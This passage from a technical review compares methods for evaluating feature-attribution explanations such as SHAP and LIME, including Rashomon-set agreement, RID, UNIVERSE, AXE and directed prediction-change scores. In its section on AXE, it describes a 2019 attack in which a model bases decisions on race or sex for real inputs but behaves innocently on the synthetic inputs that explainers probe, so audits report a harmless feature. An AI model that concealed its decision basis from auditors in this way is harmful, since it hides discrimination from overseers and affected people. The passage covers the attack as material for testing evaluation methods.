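The change of measure is enough to explain the reversal for SHAP. With a perfectly learned linear model, exact SHAP values score about 0.5 on direction under the original measures and 1 under the revised ones. Their ranking score goes from an average near 0 to exactly 1.

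LIME is the more informative case because its sign test hardly changed. Across the 100 datasets of 2024, LIME averaged about 0.5 on directionality, far below what it should achieve on a well-trained network. Its much better results in the revision must come from the data, the models or the restriction to the top features. Choosing the best model for each dataset would raise LIME's score if the earlier networks had learned the rule badly. Leaving out minor features would also raise it, because their signs are the ones a model is most likely to get wrong. Scoring the 2024 networks with the new measures would separate these causes.

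The milder verdict applies to analysts who choose an accurate model, compare SHAP values across people and look only at the main features. Reading the sign of a single SHAP value as the sign of an effect is a different practice, and the harsh verdict of 2024 still applies to it.

### Agreement among equally accurate models

An analyst who doesn't know G can still train several models and see whether their explanations agree. Wang and colleagues tested whether low agreement is a sign of poor alignment. For each dataset, they took a Rashomon set of ten models from different families but with similar accuracy, measured how far their explanations agreed, and correlated that agreement with the alignment scores. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals, assuming the 81 datasets are independent observations.

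| Explainer | Correlation with strength alignment | Correlation with direction alignment |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.792 (0.69 to 0.86) | 0.326 (0.12 to 0.51) |
| LIME | 0.695 (0.56 to 0.79) | 0.217 (0.00 to 0.42) |

Agreement between the explanations is a fairly good guide to strength. It accounts for about 63% of the variation in SHAP's strength alignment and 48% of LIME's. For direction, the figures are 11% and 5%, too little to be much practical use. Agreement between the ten models' predictions, which the analyst can measure without any explanations, was slightly better at predicting SHAP's direction alignment, with a correlation of 0.344.

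The result for strength is to be expected, because models whose importances scatter widely around the true ones also disagree with one another. Suppose each model's importances equal the true ones plus an error, and the errors are independent and equally large. If two models' importances then have a correlation of 0.64, each has a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8 with the true ones.

The rule fails when the models share an error. If all ten models gave income and credit history equal coefficients, as in the earlier example, their explanations would agree perfectly while their strength alignment stayed at 0.77. Disagreement among the models is therefore good evidence of a problem, but agreement is weaker evidence that there is none.

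Part of the correlation may also come from the explainer. Random noise in LIME makes the ten explanations less alike and also makes its rankings for M and G less alike. If LIME is noisier on some datasets than on others, agreement and alignment will rise and fall together even if the models are equally good on every dataset. The useless explainer that ranks features by column order would score 1 on both measures.

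The choice of models also matters. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) describes the CASHomon set, a recent extension of the Rashomon set that covers several model classes and their settings at once, much like the mixed group of ten. Training one network repeatedly takes less computation. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that a network's random starting weights tend to cause more variation in explanations than the other sources of randomness it tested. It also found that the number of near-optimal models is a poor guide to how much their predictions disagree, since a starting point that led to fewer good models could still lead to more disagreement.

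Ten models may be too few when a dataset has thousands of near-optimal ones. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), which lists near-optimal decision trees in order of quality, compared feature rankings based on the best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000. On the bank dataset, the ranking from the best tree had a Kendall correlation of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 trees, so the two disagreed on more pairs of features than they agreed on. With 100 trees the correlation was 0.64, and the top five features were the same as with 10,000. On the diabetes data, the correlation was already 0.71 with one tree.

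### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) had proposed a more thorough version of the same idea in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*. They use all the good models in a class, rather than a sample of ten, and repeat the analysis on many altered copies of the data.

They need the copies because the set of good models is unstable. In one test they drew 500 new datasets from 124 observations by sampling rows with replacement (the bootstrap), and the number of good decision trees ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, the importances of a feature that the true rule uses ran from −0.1 to 0.33, which suggests that a good model can do without the feature. In another, they ran from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model needs it.

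The Rashomon Importance Distribution, or RID, combines these results:

1. Draw a bootstrap resample of the data.
2. Find every model in the class whose loss is within a margin ε of the best model's loss.
3. Compute the feature's importance in each of these models.
4. Record the share of the models in which the importance is at most k, for every value of k.
5. Repeat with new resamples and average the shares.

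Suppose one resample has two good models, in which income has an importance of 0.1 and 0.3, and another has four, with importances of 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The share of models with an importance at or below 0.15 is 1/2 in the first resample and 1/4 in the second. RID at 0.15 is the average of these shares, 0.375, because each resample counts equally, however many good models it has.

The number of resamples needed for an error of at most t, with probability 1 − δ, is ln(2/δ) / (2t²). Donnelly and colleagues give 471 resamples as enough for an error of 0.075 with 90% confidence. By their formula, 267 resamples are enough for 90% confidence, and 471 give 99% confidence.

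RID approaches the true importances only under a further assumption, that models close to G in loss are also close to it in importance. Donnelly and colleagues argue that this is realistic for linear models and some others, but correlated features put it in doubt. If one feature is an exact copy of another, models with the same loss as G can divide the importance between the two in any way. RID would then show a wide spread of values. The reader would at least see that the importance is uncertain, but more data would not narrow the spread to the right value.

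They tested RID on four known rules, measuring a feature's importance by how much worse a model predicts when the feature's values are scrambled. RID separated the features each rule used from those it didn't, as did four of the other methods. In a harder test, they checked whether the range computed from one dataset contained the true rule's importance in 500 new datasets. RID's ranges did so 95% of the time, while each alternative missed almost completely on at least one feature. RID was also more reproducible. On noisy data, its ranges from independent datasets had a median overlap of 0.69, compared with less than 0.55 for two methods that consider all good models but only one version of the data.

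In a study of 14,614 HIV-infected cells, the method ranked a little-studied gene, LINC00486, as the most important of 100 variables for predicting how active the virus was. Its importance was above zero with probability 78.4%. Donnelly and colleagues describe this as strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models. That claim is too strong, because they also report that the range of importances included zero in 96.2% of the resamples, so there was nearly always a good model that didn't rely on the gene. The result still makes the gene a sensible candidate for an experiment.

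*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends RID for cases where researchers draw conflicting conclusions from the same data because each looks at only one model. RID has two limits for the problem that Wang and colleagues study. In these tests it measures how much a feature matters but not the direction of its effect, and agreement between models was least informative about direction. It also requires a model class for which a computer can find every good model, which in 2023 meant decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models. Comparing ten models is cruder, but it works with any kind of model.

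### When an important feature is missing

Neither approach helps if G depends on something the data don't contain, like the savings in the Boston example, because all the good models can then make the same error.

Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, extended the approach to this case. Imagine that lenders use one rule for people with savings and another for people without. Each rule depends only on recorded features, so each is a model that the analyst could have considered. If both rules predict reasonably well for everyone, a sufficiently generous definition of a good model will include them, and the range of importances over all the good models will include theirs. The method, UNIVERSE, then widens the range:

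lower bound = smallest importance among the good models − τ − α

upper bound = largest importance among the good models + τ + α

Here α allows for sampling error, and τ allows for the possibility that a feature's importance differs between people with and without savings because the two groups have different characteristics. The analyst has to supply τ and a limit on how badly the hidden rules may predict. This limit defines what counts as a good model.

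Donnelly and colleagues tested the bounds on four real datasets. They split each dataset in two, fitted a different small decision tree to each half, replaced the outcomes with the trees' predictions and hid which half each row came from. In all four datasets, the bounds contained the true importance more often than the target of 80%. But they used the correct values of τ and the limit, which an analyst would have to guess, so the test confirms that the mathematics works when the guesses are right.

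They also applied the method to credit data from the company FICO, where the most powerful predictor is a risk score bought from outside agencies. The score remains important in every near-optimal model of the recorded features. The best model has an accuracy of 71%, but if the analyst allows for hidden rules with an accuracy of 68%, the lower bound for the risk score reaches zero even with τ set to 0. The data therefore can't rule out that the score would be unimportant once the missing features were known, though the bank could learn whether such features exist only by collecting them. Donnelly and colleagues go further than the bound supports when they infer that banks could easily replace the score with other, more interpretable features.

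## Objections to scoring against a known model, and measures that do without one

The scores so far mostly compare an explanation with an answer that the researcher knows. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argue that a known model does not supply one correct explanation, and they propose a score that needs none. They start from three principles:

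- **Local contextualization:** when the person changes, the score should not always favour the same explanation.
- **Model relativism:** the same should hold when the model changes.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** the score should not depend on how the model treats inputs unlike the real data.

By their account, the six agreement scores of Krishna and colleagues satisfy the third principle but not the first two, while tests of how the output changes when the inputs are altered satisfy the first two but not the third.

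### The same coefficients for everyone

Agarwal and colleagues compared every person's explanation with the same logistic regression coefficients. Rawal and colleagues object to this using the example of a linear model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3. The target is (0.7, 0.3) for everyone, so the same explanation gets a perfect score for every person.

Whether it is a fault to use the same list of numbers for everyone depends on whether the explanation claims to report slopes or contributions. A linear model has the same slopes for everyone, so an explainer whose slopes varied from person to person would be wrong. Contributions vary even in a linear model, because they depend on the person's values. In a curved model the slopes vary too, so a single list is the wrong target for either.

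Rahnama and colleagues had already raised the same objection to Agarwal and colleagues' target, but they kept the known model and changed the target to coefficient × value, which differs between people and between models. The first principle is therefore an objection to only one choice of target, and it applies only to explainers that report contributions or to models with curved responses.

### Models that share a ranking

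Rawal and colleagues also point out that an explanation with two positive attributions, the first larger, gets the same scores whether the model's coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3, 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that predict about equally well. One model has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other has 0.5 and 0.3. If the features are independent and have the same variance, the two models' outputs have a correlation of 0.99. The first feature matters 2.3 times as much as the second in one model and 1.7 times as much in the other, but the same explanation gets full marks on the agreement scores for both.

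The target did change between these models. The scores didn't reflect the change because they use only ranks and signs, which is a weakness of ranking rather than of scoring against a known model. A score that uses the sizes of the attributions, such as cosine distance, would separate the two models, though by less than 0.01. Rawal and colleagues' own score uses the attributions only to pick the top features, so it can't separate two explanations with the same order either.

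The second principle applies more strongly when the target comes from the ground-truth model G, as in the 2024 scores of Wang and colleagues. That target stays the same whatever the trained model M has learned, so an explainer that ignored M and correctly guessed G's coefficients from general knowledge would get a perfect score. This holds for both linear and curved models, and it makes such scores unsuitable for finding out how two trained models differ.

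### Behaviour outside the data

The third principle matters mainly for nonlinear models, which can agree on every realistic input and differ elsewhere. Two different linear models can agree on all the data only if some feature is an exact linear combination of others. Otherwise the data determine the coefficients, and therefore the model's output everywhere.

When a feature has an exact copy, the second and third principles conflict. A model with coefficients of 3 and 1 on the feature and its copy gives the same output for every real row as a model with coefficients of 1 and 3. According to the 2026 paper, explanations should reveal such differences in mechanism. But a score based only on outputs for real rows, as the third principle requires, can't distinguish the two models.

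### Scores that disagree with one another

As further evidence, Rawal and colleagues report that when they ran seven explainers on four datasets, the ground-truth scores disagreed considerably about which explainers were best. But the scores measure different things, so they don't have to agree. On HELOC, the home-equity credit data, Agarwal and colleagues found that SHAP put 60% of feature pairs in the right order, better than the 50% expected by chance, but that its rank agreement was worse than the random explainer's. Both results can be correct, so disagreement between scores is a reason to choose the one that fits the question rather than to give up scoring against known answers.

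### What a known answer can catch

Checking whether an indirect test is right requires a known answer. Rahnama and colleagues scored explanations of the same linear regressions both against the true contributions and with an indirect deletion test, which overwrites the top-ranked features. On a dataset called Anacalt, SHAP's ranking had a correlation of 1 with the true contributions, compared with 0.42 for local permutation importance. But the deletion test gave permutation importance the better score, 45.8 against 43.9 for SHAP. A companion test that overwrote the unimportant features did put SHAP first.

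A deletion test can go wrong when contributions cancel. Suppose three features contribute 5, −4 and 3 to a prediction. Removing the two largest in magnitude, 5 and −4, changes the output by 1. Removing the first and third changes it by 8, so the wrong pair scores higher.

*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) uses this logic to test the fidelity metrics themselves. It applies each metric to the known correct explanation of a transparent model and counts the metric as wrong if it reports an error.

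A known answer can also meet Rawal and colleagues' principles. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) remove one component of an input and use the resulting fall in M's output as the known answer, which therefore depends on both the input and the model. They also generate the data so that removing a component leaves a legitimate input, which satisfies the third principle. They tested nine explainers on images, tables and time series and found significant limitations.

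Even this target suits only some explainers. Suppose the score is income × credit history + savings, all means are zero, and an applicant has values of 2, 3 and 4. Removing either income or credit history lowers the score by 6 points, while removing savings lowers it by 4. The exact SHAP values are 3, 3 and 4. Savings therefore ranks last by removal and first by SHAP, and both rankings are correct because they measure different quantities. A known answer reveals an explainer's errors only if it measures the same quantity as the explainer.

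### Prediction-gap tests

Most real models have no readable coefficients, so researchers need another check. The three checks below compare an explanation with M's outputs. They measure model faithfulness, not data alignment, so an explanation that perfectly describes a model that has learned the wrong rule can still get the highest score.

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) used coefficients as the truth where a model had them and a prediction gap for models such as neural networks. Agarwal and colleagues compute the gap as follows:

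1. Take the k features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Add a little random noise to them and hold the others fixed.
3. Record the absolute change in the predicted probability, averaged over many draws.
4. Repeat for every k and combine the results.

A large gap counts in the explanation's favour. In a second version, which adds the noise to the other features instead, a small gap is better.

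Adding noise of this kind tests how steeply the model's score changes with each feature. In the loan example, SHAP ranks credit history first and the ideal LIME ranks income first. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the score by 0.08 on average through credit history and by 0.24 through income, so LIME does three times as well on this test at k = 1. Setting the top feature to its average instead moves the score by 2.5 for SHAP's choice and 1.5 for LIME's, so which of two exact explanations ranks higher depends on how the tester changes the input.

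The published gaps for logistic regression fit this pattern:

| Explanation | Gap on HELOC | Gap on Adult Income |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.039 | 0.043 |
| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.062 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.126 |
| Plain gradient | 0.076 | 0.124 |

On the Adult data, the gradient's ranking correlated perfectly with the coefficients, while LIME's had a correlation of 0.876. LIME's gap is still slightly larger than the gradient's, so the test can't distinguish an exact ranking from a fairly good one.

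Rawal and colleagues argue that such tests favour one explainer by design. If a test measures how well an explanation predicts the output on noisy copies of the input, the explainer that fits a line to those copies scores best by definition, and that explainer is essentially LIME. The argument applies exactly to the Infidelity test, which compares the change in output that an explanation implies with the change that occurs. It applies only loosely to the prediction gap, because the gap uses only the list of top features.

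### Inputs that could not exist

Like the hybrid applicants used to compute SHAP values, the altered inputs can describe people who could not exist, such as an 18-year-old with a long credit history. M was not trained on such people, so its outputs for them may be a poor guide to its outputs for real applicants. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations (2026)* gives a medical example in which masking unimportant parts of a scan shifts a model towards predicting "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible.

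*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists two of the repairs researchers have tried. One divides the change in output by the size of the change in input. The other trains the model with random features masked, so that its training data includes inputs with gaps, but this changes the model being explained. Retraining after each deletion also changes the model, and Rahnama and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the retrained model keeps the properties of the original.

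### AXE: predicting the output from the top features

Rawal and colleagues avoid artificial inputs altogether. Their score, AXE, tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict M's output:

1. For one person, keep only the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign.
2. Find the k people in the dataset who are most similar on those features.
3. Predict M's output for the person from M's outputs for these neighbours.
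4. Repeat for everyone and report the share of correct predictions.

As printed, the algorithm leaves the person in the pool of neighbours. With k = 1, the nearest neighbour would then be the person themselves, and almost any explanation would score 1. The experiments presumably leave the person out.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate AXE with four clouds of points centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that predicts 1 whenever the first feature is positive. For the point (2, 2), neighbours on the first feature all have predictions of 1, so AXE is about 1. Neighbours on the second feature are split evenly, so AXE is about 0.5. A prediction-gap test with small noise gives 0 for both features, because the point is 2 units from the boundary. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 almost never moves the point across the boundary. A standard deviation of 2 does so 16% of the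 time but produces many unrealistic points. The example is harsher on prediction-gap tests than usual practice, since a model that outputs probabilities would normally show some change before the boundary.

The main experiment by Rawal and colleagues uses an attack from 2019 that hides discrimination from SHAP and LIME. The attacker builds a model that bases its predictions on race or sex for realistic inputs, and on a harmless feature for the unrealistic inputs that the explainers generate. SHAP or LIME then reports the harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues wrote explanations by hand, some naming the protected feature as most important and some the harmless one, and compared their scores. Across ten such models, AXE scored the correct explanation higher every time. The noise test on important features failed three times, and its counterpart on unimportant features failed seven times.

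The count of three overstates how well the noise test did. On the COMPAS data, the test scored explanations that named irrelevant features higher than the correct explanations for all four models, including two that count as successes.

The attack also happens to favour AXE, because a single feature decides almost every prediction. Neighbours on that feature therefore nearly always predict the model's output correctly, and correct explanations scored between 0.955 and 1. AXE does less well when features are correlated. Suppose M approves everyone with an above-average income and ignores age, and income and age are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95. With plenty of data and neighbours, an explanation that names age would still score about 0.90. If the data contained an exact copy of income, the copy would score the same as income.

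AXE therefore measures whether a feature predicts M's output, not whether M uses it. An auditor could conclude from a high score that a model uses race when it uses only postcode. Interactions cause the opposite error. If M approves people whose income and credit history are both above or both below average, neither feature alone predicts the output, and at n = 1 each scores no higher than an irrelevant feature. At n = 2 the pair scores 1, which is a reason to combine several values of n, as Rawal and colleagues do in their wider comparison.

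Scores for single predictions are also coarse. For one person in a diabetes dataset, they report scores of 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for Integrated Gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for plain gradients, and conclude that SHAP's explanation is the most useful. With k = 5, however, a single neighbour changes a score by 0.2.

### Directed Prediction Change

Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, start from the familiar test of replacing features with their averages, one after another. They run it once from the most important feature down and once from the least important up, then measure the area between the two resulting curves. They prove that for a linear model, methods such as Integrated Gradients get the best possible score. The gradient, which describes the model's slopes exactly, scored only slightly better than random attributions.

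Their remedy is to take account of directions. At each step they multiply the change in output by the sign of the attribution and by the direction in which the feature moved. (The printed formula uses the sign of the feature's new value, which would make every result zero when the average is zero, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.) For the loan applicant:

| Feature | Move to the average | Change in score | Directed change, ideal LIME | Directed change, SHAP |
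|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | up 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Debt | up 1 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Credit history | down 2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A positive number means the attribution has the same sign as the slope. SHAP fails on income and debt, as it did on directionality. Iselborn and colleagues found the same in practice with a linear model of the HELOC data, where the version of SHAP for neural networks often scored below random attributions. They recommend the directed score for explainers that report slopes and the undirected score for explainers that compare the input with a baseline, so users must know which kind they have before choosing the test.

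The directed score takes little compute and involves no random sampling. On images of skin lesions, it needed 40 runs of the model per explanation, compared with 640 for Infidelity, and took about 594 seconds rather than 4,925. The mean speed-up was 8.3-fold and the median 9.9-fold.

To see whether the two tests measure the same property, Iselborn and colleagues compared them over 4,744 explainer settings. Lower Infidelity is better, so the correlation should be negative if they do. With LIME left out, it ranged from −0.42 to −0.71. Among LIME's settings alone, it was −0.83 for the linear HELOC model but +0.70 for the HELOC network, where settings that scored well on one test generally scored badly on the other. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this to the narrow spread of the Infidelity values and count the result in favour of their own score. They may be right, but the network results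 can't settle the question, because the network, unlike the linear model, has no known slope to check the scores against.

The step to the average can also be too long. Suppose a model's score is income² − 1.5 × income, the average income is 0 and the applicant's is 1. The slope at the applicant's income is +0.5, but lowering the income to 0 raises the model's score by 0.5, so the test marks the correct slope as wrong. Iselborn and colleagues suggest trying smaller, local changes, which would also reduce the number of unrealistic inputs. They report that the test's score is less accurate for images, where each step alters many pixels at once.

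### From simulated tables to real data

Simulations give a known answer, but the conditions that make the answer certain also make the data unusual. Agarwal and colleagues designed a generator to ensure that an accurate model learns the rule planted in the data. The generator requires independent features and well-separated clusters of people, which few business datasets have.

Rahnama and colleagues checked whether trends in simulated data also appear in real data. In their simulated data, logistic regressions that predicted better also got more accurate explanations. Across 20 real datasets, those that predicted better got less accurate explanations from all three explainers. The real datasets also differ in how many categorical features they have, which had a large effect on the scores, so the reversal may have little to do with predictive accuracy. For naive Bayes models, the simulated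 and real trends agreed.

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested the same five explainers on simulated data and then on real data. One was Katakam's own, also called AGOP-IxG, which filters a network's gradients to remove noise. The simulated data had 20 features, most of them irrelevant, and the target was each feature's contribution under the true rule. The table gives average rank correlations. The second column gives the highest value that an explainer with no tied scores could reach, assuming the target covers only the formula for the predicted class. This maximum is below 1 because the irrelevant features all tie at zero in the target.

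| Simulated rule | Highest possible | LIME | SHAP | AGOP-IxG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.76 | 0.696 | 0.642 | 0.707 |
| Curved, few features | 0.52 to 0.62 | 0.358 | 0.511 | 0.516 |
| Interactions | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.230 | 0.466 | 0.534 |

SHAP's score fell from 0.642 to 0.511, but the maximum fell by about as much, so its explanations may not have got worse. LIME's score fell too far for the lower maximum to explain the drop. A good result for LIME on linear data, which most of Wang and colleagues' 2024 simulations used, is little evidence of how well it will do on a curved rule.

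On real data, the explainers differed very little. Katakam overwrote the features that each explainer ranked highest overall, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy. On both the census income data and the credit card default data, all five explainers scored about 0.4, within 0.01 of one another. Their order also changed, as AGOP-IxG, the winner on the simulated data, came last on the income data, and LIME, which was last on both nonlinear simulations, came first on the credit card data.

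Katakam attributes this to the change of test, from one person's explanation to an average ranking, and regards the simulations as the better guide to individual explanations. The change of test could be the cause, because the data and the test changed together. But the simulated results did not help predict which explainer would do best on the real tables.

Rahnama and colleagues propose a more modest use for simple models, as a sanity check. They argue that an explainer that fails on a linear model is very unlikely to work on a complex one, though success on a linear model doesn't guarantee that it will. This argument is sound when the explainer causes the failure, but it doesn't apply when the failure comes from the quantity being estimated, as when exact SHAP values don't match the signs of the slopes.

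### Larger models

That mismatch seems to recur inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The study altered 116 of these features directly and compared the effects with SHAP's values. With a linear classifier on the features, SHAP's importances correlated with the measured effects at 0.26, and its directions at −0.05, no better than chance. The classifier's own weights correlated at 0.41 on direction.

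The sign flip in the loan example probably explains why the SHAP values lacked the information about direction that was present in the weights used to compute them. With a small neural network as the classifier, SHAP's importances reached a rank correlation of 0.28, and no method's directions were significantly better than chance. That correlation accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranks, so even the importances were a weak guide to which features mattered when the researchers changed them.
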